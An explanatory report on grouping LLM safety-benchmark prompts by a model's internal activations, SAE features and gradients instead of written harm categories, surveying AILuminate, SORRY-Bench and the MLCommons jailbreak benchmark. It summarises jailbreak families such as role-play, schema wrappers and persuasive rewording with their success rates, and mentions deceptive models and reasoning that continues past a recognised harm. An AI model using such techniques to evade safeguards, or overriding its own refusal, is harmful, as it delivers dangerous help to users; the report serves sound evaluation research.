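# Organising safety evaluation datasets by a model's internal computation instead of human harm categories

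## What is a safety evaluation dataset, and what does it mean to organise one?

A safety evaluation dataset is a collection of prompts that testers give a language model to measure how often it behaves unacceptably. A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it to continue, usually a question or instruction. The testers judge the model's response to each prompt and count the failures. Developers use these counts when deciding whether to release a model, and customers use them when deciding whether to buy one.

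Most of these datasets sort their prompts by a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories written by people, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. Some researchers instead run the texts through a model, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and group texts that produce similar numbers into internal clusters. They hope these clusters will reveal failure modes that nobody thought to put on the list. A failure mode is a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour with a condition that brings it about.

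### What a test item consists of

A test item has a prompt, a response and a judgement. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is typical. The tester sends each prompt to the target model, the model being tested, and an automatic evaluator marks the response as violating or nonviolating (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The judgement applies only to the response, so a model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions passes. The score is the percentage of violating responses, which MLCommons reports for the whole set and for each hazard category.

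The evaluator here is a group of language models, and people check a small share of its verdicts. MLCommons tuned it to miss few bad responses, so it also flags a good number of acceptable ones. Ghosh and colleagues name evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they have seen in the scores. Regrouping the items does not remove this error, because the new groups contain the same mistaken verdicts.

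Judgements can be scores rather than a yes or no. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, annotators score each response on two scales, Legitimization and Enablement. A separate document defines which scores count as a violation, so MLCommons can change the threshold without rewriting the scoring rubric.

### Why the grouping matters

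Testers usually fix the categories before anyone writes a prompt, so the categories determine what gets sampled. AILuminate's official set holds 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, and outside suppliers wrote them to that quota. The equal split comes from the list of hazards, since users presumably don't ask about defamation as often as suicide. Categories can also exclude prompts. Under the grading rubric in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a prompt whose testing intent does not match its category counts as poor, and someone must rewrite it. This rule is sensible for keeping a dataset tidy, but it means that a prompt that fits no category will not survive in its original form.

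How prompts are grouped also determines which results are averaged together. Suppose a model gives 40 violating responses to the 1,000 fraud prompts and none to any others. Its fraud score is 4%, and its overall score is about 0.3%. If all 40 failures came from the 50 fraud prompts that asked the model to fill in a table, the failure rate on those prompts is 80%. A developer would want to know that, but the report wouldn't show it because "asks for a table" is not a category.

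The way a dataset is organised affects which gaps testers can see. Coverage is the share of a defined set, such as categories or clusters, that a dataset tests, so testers can only see gaps in a set that somebody has defined. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found a clear lack of non-English prompts and of naturalistic ones. The reviewers found these gaps because they looked at the language and source of the prompts, and they would have missed both if they had sorted only by type of harm.

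People who build benchmarks already know this. Ghosh and colleagues point out that their per-hazard scores assume a bad response belongs to the same category as its prompt, which is often false. For example, a defamation prompt can produce a response that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. They suggest also grading by other groupings, such as the kind of user or the jailbreaking technique. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives related advice on behalf of its ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to measure the sub-components of a skill separately, and to prefer diverse test items so that a quirk shared by many items does not determine the result. The network wrote this mainly for capability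 tests, but the reasoning also applies to safety. It does not explain how to find the sub-components when nobody knows them in advance.

### From text to activations

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, a feed-forward step processes each token by itself, and the model adds both results to the token's vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted,

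$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes as the model processes a prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats "representations" as a synonym, and many papers use that word instead. Each prompt produces one activation vector for every token at every layer. To compare whole prompts, a researcher has to reduce these to a single vector per prompt, for instance by choosing one layer and taking the last token's vector or the maximum across tokens. This choice can change which prompts are grouped together.

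Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests of behaviour alone can miss sophisticated failures such as deception, which is one reason to examine a model's internal computation. They leave open whether today's methods for reading internals are good enough to deal with such failures. They also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. For instance, two refusals may read the same while the computation behind them differs.

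### Gradients, attributions, features and embeddings

Activations are the simplest thing to record. A gradient measures sensitivity instead. Take some output of the model, say the probability $y$ that its answer begins with "Sure", and ask how much $y$ would change if an activation $h$ moved a little:

$$g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed during use. If two prompts have similar weight gradients, training on either one would push the weights in similar directions.

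An attribution estimates how much an internal component contributed to a given output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the attribution from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a derivative, the effect that one more unit of $s$ would have on $t$. A component gets zero if it is inactive or has no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues calculate these attributions in a "replacement model", a more readable substitute for the original. On a varied set of ordinary prompts, the best replacement for their small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. They can correct the replacement model on any one prompt until its outputs match exactly, but it may still compute them differently, so they check its attributions by perturbing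 the original model and observing what changes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands. A feature is one direction or unit in a model's internals, and it often has a verbal label such as "mentions of dogs". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the common training objective, which in simplified notation is to make

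$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

as small as possible on average. The first term punishes the SAE for rebuilding the activation $h$ badly (its attempt is $\hat{h}$), and the second punishes it for using too many features $z$ at once. Nothing in the formula asks for features that people can understand. The labels come afterwards, typically from a language model that looks at a handful of phrases that set the feature off and a handful that do not. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis, one that needs testing on text the labeller never saw.

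A semantic embedding is a vector that represents what a text means, and it generally comes from a separate model built for that purpose. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Embeddings take little compute and work well for finding texts on the same topic, but they are less suited to finding texts that show the same behaviour. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of texts for "model stuck in repetitive loop". The semantic embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE features returned a more useful result for finding misbehaviour, a text stuck in a loop that repeated the same French phrase.

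### Clustering

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the goal of clustering as dividing points into groups so that points in the same group are similar and points in different groups are not. Clustering a test set requires a vector for each item, a measure of similarity, an algorithm and, for the two algorithms below, a number of clusters.

K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until little changes. Spectral clustering builds a graph that links similar items, uses it to give every item new coordinates that place tightly linked items close together, and then usually runs k-means on those coordinates. In both cases the analyst chooses k, and the algorithm returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. Even 26 objects can be partitioned in about 50 quintillion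 ways, according to *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025).

AILuminate computed semantic embeddings of its own safety prompts, grouped them into 13 clusters with k-means, and had GPT-4 name each cluster. Two hazard names, violent crimes and intellectual property, were each given to two clusters, so the prompts' meanings did not match the hazard categories one to one. These clusters reflect what the prompts mean, not the internal computation of a model under test. The exercise was also meant to check the prompts rather than to search for failures.

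The most common score for a clustering is the silhouette. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An item with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.6. If the two values are swapped, it scores −0.6, which suggests it is in the wrong cluster. Items on the border between clusters score near 0. Analysts often try several values of k and keep the one with the highest average score over all items.

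A low average silhouette score is hard to interpret, because it can come from a bad clustering or from data that have no clean groups to find. Sträng and Dinh therefore compute a ceiling for each dataset. If no grouping could score above 0.30, then 0.29 is a good result. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) notes that the score can also mislead when clusters differ in shape, density and especially size. This is a problem for safety work, where the interesting group might be fifteen prompts out of thousands. Jiang and colleagues chose not to use the silhouette because it may not reflect whether a clustering is useful for exploration. They wrote a description of each cluster and tested whether a language model, given only the descriptions, could assign each text to its original cluster.

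### Two claims

The case for organising test sets by a model's internal computation rests on two easily confused claims. The first is that the resulting clusters differ from human categories, and the second is that this difference exposes real failures.

The first claim is fairly easy to test. A researcher can label every prompt with its harm category and its cluster, then measure how well the two groupings agree, using a standard measure such as the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. A low value would establish the first claim for that dataset and clustering method.

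Clusters based on a model's activations could differ from human harm categories and still be useless for safety. Activations carry information about a prompt's length, its language and whether it ends in a question mark, and prompts may well cluster along any of these lines. To show that the clusters are useful for safety, someone has to run the target model on the prompts in a cluster, judge the responses, and find a failure that the category scores had hidden, preferably one that recurs on fresh prompts.

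Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems in two ways. Clustering by semantic embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. Clustering by SAE features, limited to those with labels related to step-by-step reasoning, grouped them by how the writer set out the argument. The same texts can therefore fall into different groups depending on which representation is used. But these texts were not safety prompts, the experiment compared SAE features with semantic embeddings and not with a harm taxonomy, and it did not confirm a failure in any model.

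### Whose internals?

The SAE in that experiment belonged to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used only to read the solutions. Jiang and colleagues call a model in this role a reader model, and they stress that it can describe text that another model wrote. The target model and the reader model may be the same, but often they are different.

If the activations come from the target model, a cluster is evidence about how that model processes those prompts. If they come from a separate reader model, the cluster is evidence about the text as the reader represents it. A reader can still be useful, because it might pick out a group of prompts on which the target fails badly, but it cannot show that the target treats those prompts alike. Outside testers of a commercial model often have to use a reader, because reading a model's internals (white-box work) requires access to its weights, and they generally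 have only its inputs and outputs (black-box work).

The SAE used to read a dataset may also lack some features. The one that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, but they found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, had removed many of the harmful features. This hardly matters for most text analysis, but a safety test could need the missing features.

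Even when researchers read the target itself, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn, a feature can predict an outcome well without being something the model uses to produce it. Researchers can also look inside a model without reorganising the test set. *DANGERLENS* (2026) reads dangerous content out of a model's internals, but it first sorts its prompts into eight kinds of harm, which were drawn from existing benchmarks and settled before looking at any output.

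## What do human-written harm categories do well, and what can they hide?

People who build a benchmark from a harm taxonomy usually write a list of categories, define a bad response for each, collect a set number of prompts per category, run the target model on them and report a failure rate for each category. The lists vary between benchmarks more than one might expect.

### From a list of harms to a score

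AILuminate has twelve hazard categories. Five are physical, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as privacy and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning a company can leave them out if they don't matter for its product. Ghosh and colleagues define acceptable responses for every category. For example, a model may describe a violent crime, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, a naive one who asks outright and a knowledgeable one who adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. There are 24,000 prompts in total, including a practice set for developers. MLCommons converts the violation rates into five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

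*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, uses a much finer list of 44 categories in four domains. The team merged the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets, split up vague entries such as "illegal activities", and had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into the new list. Four authors then read every prompt that GPT-4 had put under "Others" and decided whether the list needed changing. They repeated this until all four were satisfied. This process does search for missing categories, but it can only find harms that already appear in a prompt from one of the ten datasets. The finished benchmark has ten prompts per category, 440 in total, so one response changes a category's score by ten percentage points.

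In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort harms into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. They compared safety standards, AI companies' usage policies and earlier benchmarks, kept the categories that came up repeatedly and merged near-duplicates. This is a reasonable way to get a list that most people would accept, but it leaves out any harm that only one source included.

The three lists categorise harms differently. AILuminate's "nonviolent crimes" category includes fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking, which HarmProfile spreads over three categories. HarmProfile also has a misinformation category, which AILuminate lacks.

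Category scores show differences that an overall average would hide. Ma and colleagues scored 23 models from 0 to 1 on the harmful content they produced. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for help with jailbreaks but only 0.35 for copyright. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, all now old, and found that on average they fulfilled only about one in ten requests involving harassment, child-related crimes or sexual crimes, while most readily gave legal advice. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content, which most earlier GPT models had refused. Xie and colleagues link this change to a policy OpenAI published in May 2024 that permits the topic. A category that matches a line in a company's policy makes this kind of change easy to see.

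### Categories that are not topics

Written categories can describe how a failure comes about, as well as its topic, without anyone looking inside the model. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, from MLCommons (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model. It does this because users of the earlier benchmarks could not tell which manipulations a model resists, or whether one that works for one hazard also works for others.

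MLCommons then used this taxonomy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves, which are the narrowest groups. One category covers role-play and templates, another encoding and Unicode tricks, and another wrappers and schemas, which place the request inside a structured format. Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. The hazard is a separate label, so one prompt can count under both "privacy" and "role-play". Testers could also label each prompt with its internal cluster.

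*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence in a model's written reasoning by its role rather than its topic. Its 16 categories include "refusal suppression", where the reasoning indicates that the model should refuse but the model continues anyway. The sentence "this activity is illegal" counts as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows. The dataset has 56,931 sentences from four open-weight models, and another language model labelled most of the sentences.

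In both projects, people drew up the categories by reading text, without using activations, and could only list mechanisms someone had already noticed. MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and does not develop new ones. Kakkar and colleagues based their categories on 691 sentences from 13 reasoning traces. They point out that a detector cannot find a mechanism its taxonomy leaves out, which presumably applies to their own taxonomy too.

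Internal clusters therefore have to reveal failures that labels for topic and attack type both miss. If they only improve on a list of topics, a tester might get the same result by adding a column for the type of attack.

### How even scores can hide a failure

The table-filling failures in the earlier example all fell under fraud, but failures can also be spread across every category. Suppose a test set has ten categories of 100 prompts each, and the target model fails on 3% of the prompts in every category, so no category stands out in the report. Suppose also that four prompts in each category ask the model to correct mistakes in a draft, and that all three failures in each category are among those four. The model then fails on 30 of the 40 prompts with that wording, or 75%.

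Let $p$ be the share of a category's prompts that use the wording, $r$ the failure rate on those prompts and $r_0$ the failure rate on the rest. The category's score is

$$f = p\,r + (1-p)\,r_0 = 0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.96 \times 0 = 0.03$$

The 3% failure rate therefore depends on how often the prompt writers used this wording, as well as on the model. If they had used it in 8% of prompts, the same model would have failed on 6%. If a fifth of real harmful requests used it, the model would fail on 15% of all real harmful requests. Splitting the categories into narrower topics would not help much, because the wording appears in all of them.

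An analyst who already knows which prompts failed can always put the 30 failures in a group of 40 and get a high failure rate. The group is informative only if it was defined without using the failures and new prompts with the same wording also fail at a high rate.

Real test results show a similar, though less neat, pattern. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworded by jailbreak attacks. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 14.8% to 22.7% across the eleven hazards. When the same responses were sorted by type of attack, the rate ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%. Role-play and templates had the highest rate, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. A developer who saw only the hazard scores would think the problem was fairly evenly spread.

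For plain requests, the unsafe rate was 1.6% for violent crimes and 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the rate for violent crimes rose to 16.7%, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly. So topic categories seem to describe a model's behaviour better when nobody is trying to get around its training.

These numbers are rough. The results cover only eleven attacks in seven of the eight categories, so some categories may rest on a single attack. The averages also don't show that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The biggest worry is the automatic evaluator, which wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses when MLCommons checked it against human labels. It flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack, so it cannot have made this error at the same rate throughout the benchmark. Its error rate must therefore vary with the kind of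 response, and some of the difference between attack types could come from the evaluator.

Xie and colleagues found that wording had an even larger effect. They rewrote each of their 440 prompts in 20 ways and tested eight models. When they added technical terms, the share of unsafe requests that each model fulfilled rose by 8 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the original requests and 95% of those rewritten with a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. Most encodings, such as Morse code, lowered the share because the models could not interpret them.

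Both studies tested the target models on safety prompts and measured their failures without examining their internals. They are good evidence that topic scores can hide failures that depend on wording. But people had listed all these wordings in advance, so neither study shows that internal clusters would find one nobody had listed.

### Do people mean the same thing by a category?

Two benchmarks can use the same category name and measure different things. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tests for this by comparing how benchmarks rank models. If "privacy" is one thing, two benchmarks' privacy rankings should be more similar than a single benchmark's rankings on privacy and on its other categories. Some categories failed this test, and a model's rank depended more on the benchmark used than on the harm the benchmark was meant to measure. Benchmarks that agree well overall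 can still disagree about a particular category.

The prompts differ between benchmarks too. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) pooled prompts from five safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, GretelAI and AILuminate. They calculated that they needed 8,175 prompts, or 1,635 from each dataset. They embedded the prompts with MiniLM, a small embedding model, reduced each embedding to two numbers with UMAP, and clustered the results with k-means.

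They settled on six clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.472, and name five of them: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth is probably controlled substances, which they mention as a neighbour of criminal planning. The datasets covered the clusters unevenly, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

A score of 0.472 suggests moderately well-separated groups, but it probably overstates the separation. Bennion and colleagues compared several combinations of settings and chose one with a top score, and UMAP can distort the distances used to calculate the silhouette. Prompt length may also have affected the result. The median prompt is over 700 characters long in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three datasets.

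The naming step matters more for finding unlisted failures, because even a cluster that cut across the usual harms would probably have received a familiar name. GPT-4 named each cluster after seeing four of its prompts. It had to choose a category from the AEGIS 2.0 harm taxonomy or answer "Other", and it never answered "Other". The study compares the contents of safety datasets, but it could not confirm a failure because the embeddings came from a separate model and no target model answered the prompts.

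People also disagree about whether a given request is harmful at all. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write versions of existing safety prompts at eleven levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (clearly harmful). They chose 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones, and asked 100 people to rate all of them for harm from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One contested prompt asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

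The disagreement was partly predictable. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones, but these effects were small. In separate statistical models, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while traits of the raters explained about 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. Li and colleagues selected for borderline prompts, so their results can't show how much people would disagree about a typical benchmark. But the results suggest that a failure rate in a borderline category depends on whose judgement the testers adopt, and regrouping the prompts would not change that.

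*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a model judge's instructions, without changing their meaning, could move the measured rate of harmful responses by more than 20 percentage points. The copyright category was especially sensitive. A five-point gap between two categories may therefore mean very little.

### What a written list is good for

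One advantage of human-written harm categories is that they don't depend on the model being tested. MLCommons can apply the same twelve definitions to any model, including future ones. Clusters made from one model's activations are harder to reuse. To test a second model, the tester must either make new clusters, which changes what the scores refer to, or keep the old ones, which may not match how the second model processes the prompts.

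Named categories also help with accountability, because a buyer or regulator needs to know what a test covered and why. MLCommons left specialised advice out of the jailbreak benchmark because the standard only requires a disclaimer there, and a user who goes to the trouble of a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. Anyone can read that reason and dispute it. Named categories also let outsiders contribute. MLCommons had planned its disclosure policy with child-safety experts, who advised that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Experts would probably struggle to give such advice about a cluster identified only by a number.

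Written categories can also follow the law. AILuminate's definitions refer to offences such as money laundering, labour trafficking and the illegal manufacture of firearms. The link is imperfect because laws differ between countries. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. But a tester can rewrite a definition for another country, and a lawyer can check it.

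A list also makes rare harms hard to overlook. In the ten datasets behind SORRY-Bench, fraud prompts outnumbered self-harm prompts by more than three to one. Xie and colleagues noticed this because both harms were on their list, and they wrote new prompts to even out the numbers. With clustering, a rare harm may not stand out. AILuminate, one of the five datasets that Bennion and colleagues clustered, has a category for child sexual exploitation, but it is not among the cluster names they list.

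Finally, people can test for distinctions that a model may not represent. Under AILuminate's standard, a damaging falsehood about someone who died at least 25 years ago is acceptable. A person can test this boundary by writing prompts about people who died 24 and 26 years ago, but there is no obvious reason for a model's activations to separate the two groups. If the model has no feature for the boundary, researchers who measure coverage against its internal features instead of a written list would miss it.

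## How can prompts be grouped by what a model computes?

Grouping prompts by a model's computation takes six steps: choose which token and layer to read, choose what to record, scale the numbers, choose a measure of similarity, cluster, and inspect the result. The choices made before clustering can determine whether prompts are grouped by their subject, their wording or the response the model is about to give.

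### Which token and which layer

Chat software usually adds the same few formatting tokens after every prompt, just before the model starts its response. The last of these tokens is a natural place to read the model's internal vector. The token is always the same, so differences in its vector between prompts must come from what the attention steps brought in from the rest of the prompt. The model also uses this vector to choose the first word of its response, so the vector probably contains some information about whether the model will refuse.

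A single token's vector can miss information from earlier in the text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, either joined the vectors of the last few tokens into one long vector or added up the vectors of all the tokens. Joining puts a lot of weight on how a text ends, while adding lets a long harmless preamble outweigh one dangerous sentence. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged the vectors within each sentence and clustered sentences instead of whole texts. This could suit responses that turn harmful halfway through.

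Early layers tend to reflect the words in the prompt, and the last layers tend to reflect the word the model is about to write. Middle layers often work well, but there is no rule for choosing one. Venhoff and colleagues tried six layers spread through each model and kept the ones that gave the best categories.

### What to record

Raw activations are the option that takes the least computation, because the model already produces them when it processes a prompt. One token at one layer gives at most a few thousand numbers in most open models. These activations reflect whatever the model has computed about the text so far, including information it will not use in its response.

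SAE features take more compute at the start, because someone has to train an SAE for the model and layer being studied. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on about 2 billion tokens. Once the SAE is trained, each prompt takes little compute, and a researcher can read the features' labels to see what the prompts in a cluster have in common. But SAEs lose some information. Theirs failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so the clusters could not reflect any behaviour that depended on the missing part.

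A weight gradient describes how training on a text would change the model. It covers all the layers, unlike activations from one layer. Researchers get it by running the model forwards and then backwards, which takes a few times as much compute as reading the prompt. Storage is a bigger problem, because the gradient has one number for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, and 10,000 take up 160 terabytes. Researchers therefore shrink the gradients before clustering them.

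Attributions combine the two. For a component with activation $a$ and some output measure $m$, Marks and colleagues estimate what would happen to $m$ if they set the component to zero:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

Suppose $m$ is the model's error on the next word, $a$ is 2 and the derivative is −0.4. Switching the component off would then raise the error by about 0.8, so the component was reducing the error. Apart from the sign, this estimate is the product of activity and influence that Ameisen and colleagues use. The formula estimates the effect of every component after a couple of passes through the model, whereas measuring the effects exactly would need a separate run for each component. The estimate is generally good, but it can be too low in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the derivative over ten steps between $a$ and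 zero, which is slower but more accurate.

Gradients and attributions both require the researcher to choose an output to explain, and this choice affects the clusters a lot. For example, attributions for "the response begins with a refusal" group prompts by what makes the model refuse.

Some methods are more unusual. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses "susceptibilities". It makes many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and measures how a quantity tied to each attention head (one of the units that carry out the attention step) varies with the model's error on a given token. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how the model's error on them changed during training, measured along particular directions in weight space. In a model that learned addition, this method found a cluster for carrying digits that clustering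 on the plain error curves had missed. It needs copies of the model saved throughout training, which outside testers rarely have. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) clusters responses by both their meaning and their attributions.

### Scaling can decide the answer

Suppose a researcher records four features for four prompts. One feature is active when the subject is weapons, one when it is fraud, one when the request is framed as a story, and one when the model is about to refuse.

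| Prompt | Weapons | Fraud | Story framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, a plain weapons request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| P2, a weapons request in a story | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P3, a plain fraud request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| P4, a fraud request in a story | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Every vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine similarities are

$$\cos(P_1,P_3)=\frac{2\times 2}{5}=0.8,\qquad \cos(P_1,P_2)=\frac{1\times 1}{5}=0.2$$

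The plain requests form one group and the stories another. A safety tester would want this grouping because it suggests that story framing stops the model from refusing, whatever the subject.

Multiplying the two subject features by three changes P1 to (3, 0, 0, 2), and its similarity becomes 4/13 = 0.31 with P3 and 9/13 = 0.69 with P2. Although the model and the prompts haven't changed, the clusters are now weapons and fraud, which a harm taxonomy would have given without this analysis.

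One remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that larger numbers don't give a feature more weight. In this example, every entry becomes 1 or −1, and P1 has a similarity of exactly 0 with both P2 and P3, so the algorithm would have to pick a grouping arbitrarily. Both groupings are real patterns in the data, and the researcher has to decide which one matters for the question.

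In practice, vectors also tend to share a large common component, which makes them all look similar. In *G³-LoRA* (2026), which groups training data for a video model, the raw gradients of every pair of categories had a positive similarity, so the researchers removed the shared direction before clustering. Gordon and colleagues standardise each column of their data and then subtract each row's average for much the same reason.

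Another problem with gradients is that a model's error is far more sensitive to small weight changes in some directions than in others, and the sensitive directions can dominate the comparison. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the gradient's component along each direction by the square root of that direction's estimated sensitivity. This is a sensible default, but it is still a choice about how much each direction should count.

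### Similarity, clustering and inspection

Most researchers compare the scaled vectors by cosine similarity. Spectral clustering needs similarities that are never negative, and cosines can be, so some convert the cosine $c$ to an angular similarity:

$$1-\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

Angular similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the unscaled example, it would be 0.80 between P1 and P3 and 0.56 between P1 and P2.

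Spectral clustering usually compares every pair of items, so the computation grows quickly, from about 50 million pairs for 10,000 items to 5 billion for 100,000. Marks and colleagues used it for 8,192 texts and switched to k-means for 100,000. K-means uses ordinary distance instead of angle, but if every vector has length 1, the closest pairs by distance are also the closest by angle.

Both algorithms put every item in some cluster, which may be a poor fit for a safety dataset in which most prompts are unremarkable and a few share an odd failure. Gordon and colleagues instead link each token to its nearest neighbours and look for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They keep the good groups, discard the rest and repeat. From 780,000 tokens processed by Pythia-14M, a very small open model, they got 510 clusters, with some tokens left in no cluster. The clusters vary widely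 in size. For example, one of prepositions has 7,071 tokens and one of dashes has 60.

The last step is to find out what the members of a cluster have in common. Usually a person reads some of them, or a language model writes a description for a person to check. Gordon and colleagues did both, and found that asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for italics, so clusters can separate different uses of the same token.

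### Small sparse autoencoders as a clustering method

A prompt can belong to more than one natural group. P2 is about weapons and is also a story, but an algorithm that allows one cluster per prompt can represent only one of these facts. Venhoff and colleagues avoid this problem by using unusually small SAEs, which have between 5 and 50 features, at most three of which can be active for any sentence. Because there are so few features, each one has to represent a broad type of sentence. The strongest feature gives the sentence's main category, and up to two others can represent its other characteristics.

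They applied this to nine "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, they collected reasoning on 12,102 exam questions, about 430,000 sentences, and trained SAEs at six layers and ten sizes. For each feature, a language model read the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then wrote a title and description. Language-model graders then scored each set of categories on whether the descriptions picked out the right sentences, how well sentences fitted their categories and how distinct the categories were. The scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories.

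SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run could give different categories. Venhoff and colleagues trained one 15-feature SAE five times, and on average 93.3% of the features in one run had a close match in another. They cite a rate of about 30% for large SAEs. Human annotators also produced labels that matched 14 of the 15 categories for one model. This is decent evidence that the categories reflect something stable in the activations.

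Finding directions in a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't evidence that the model uses them. Venhoff and colleagues point out that an SAE finds the directions that explain the most variation, which may not be the ones that cause a behaviour. An SAE with 15 features is also likely to miss rare failures, because its features will go to the most common patterns.

### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

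Much of this work goes back to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), who tried to explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* why bigger models make fewer errors. They conjectured that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. To list these quanta, they developed Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), which groups predictions that seem to use the same quantum.

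An item in QDG is one token $y_i$ together with the text $x_i$ before it. The loss $L$ is the model's error on that token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. For each item, Michaud and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ and scale it to length 1:

$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i),\qquad \hat g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair, convert it to an angular similarity with the formula above, and run spectral clustering on the result.

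If a model uses the same internal part for two predictions, their gradients should both be large and similar for the weights in that part, and close to zero elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for this shared use.

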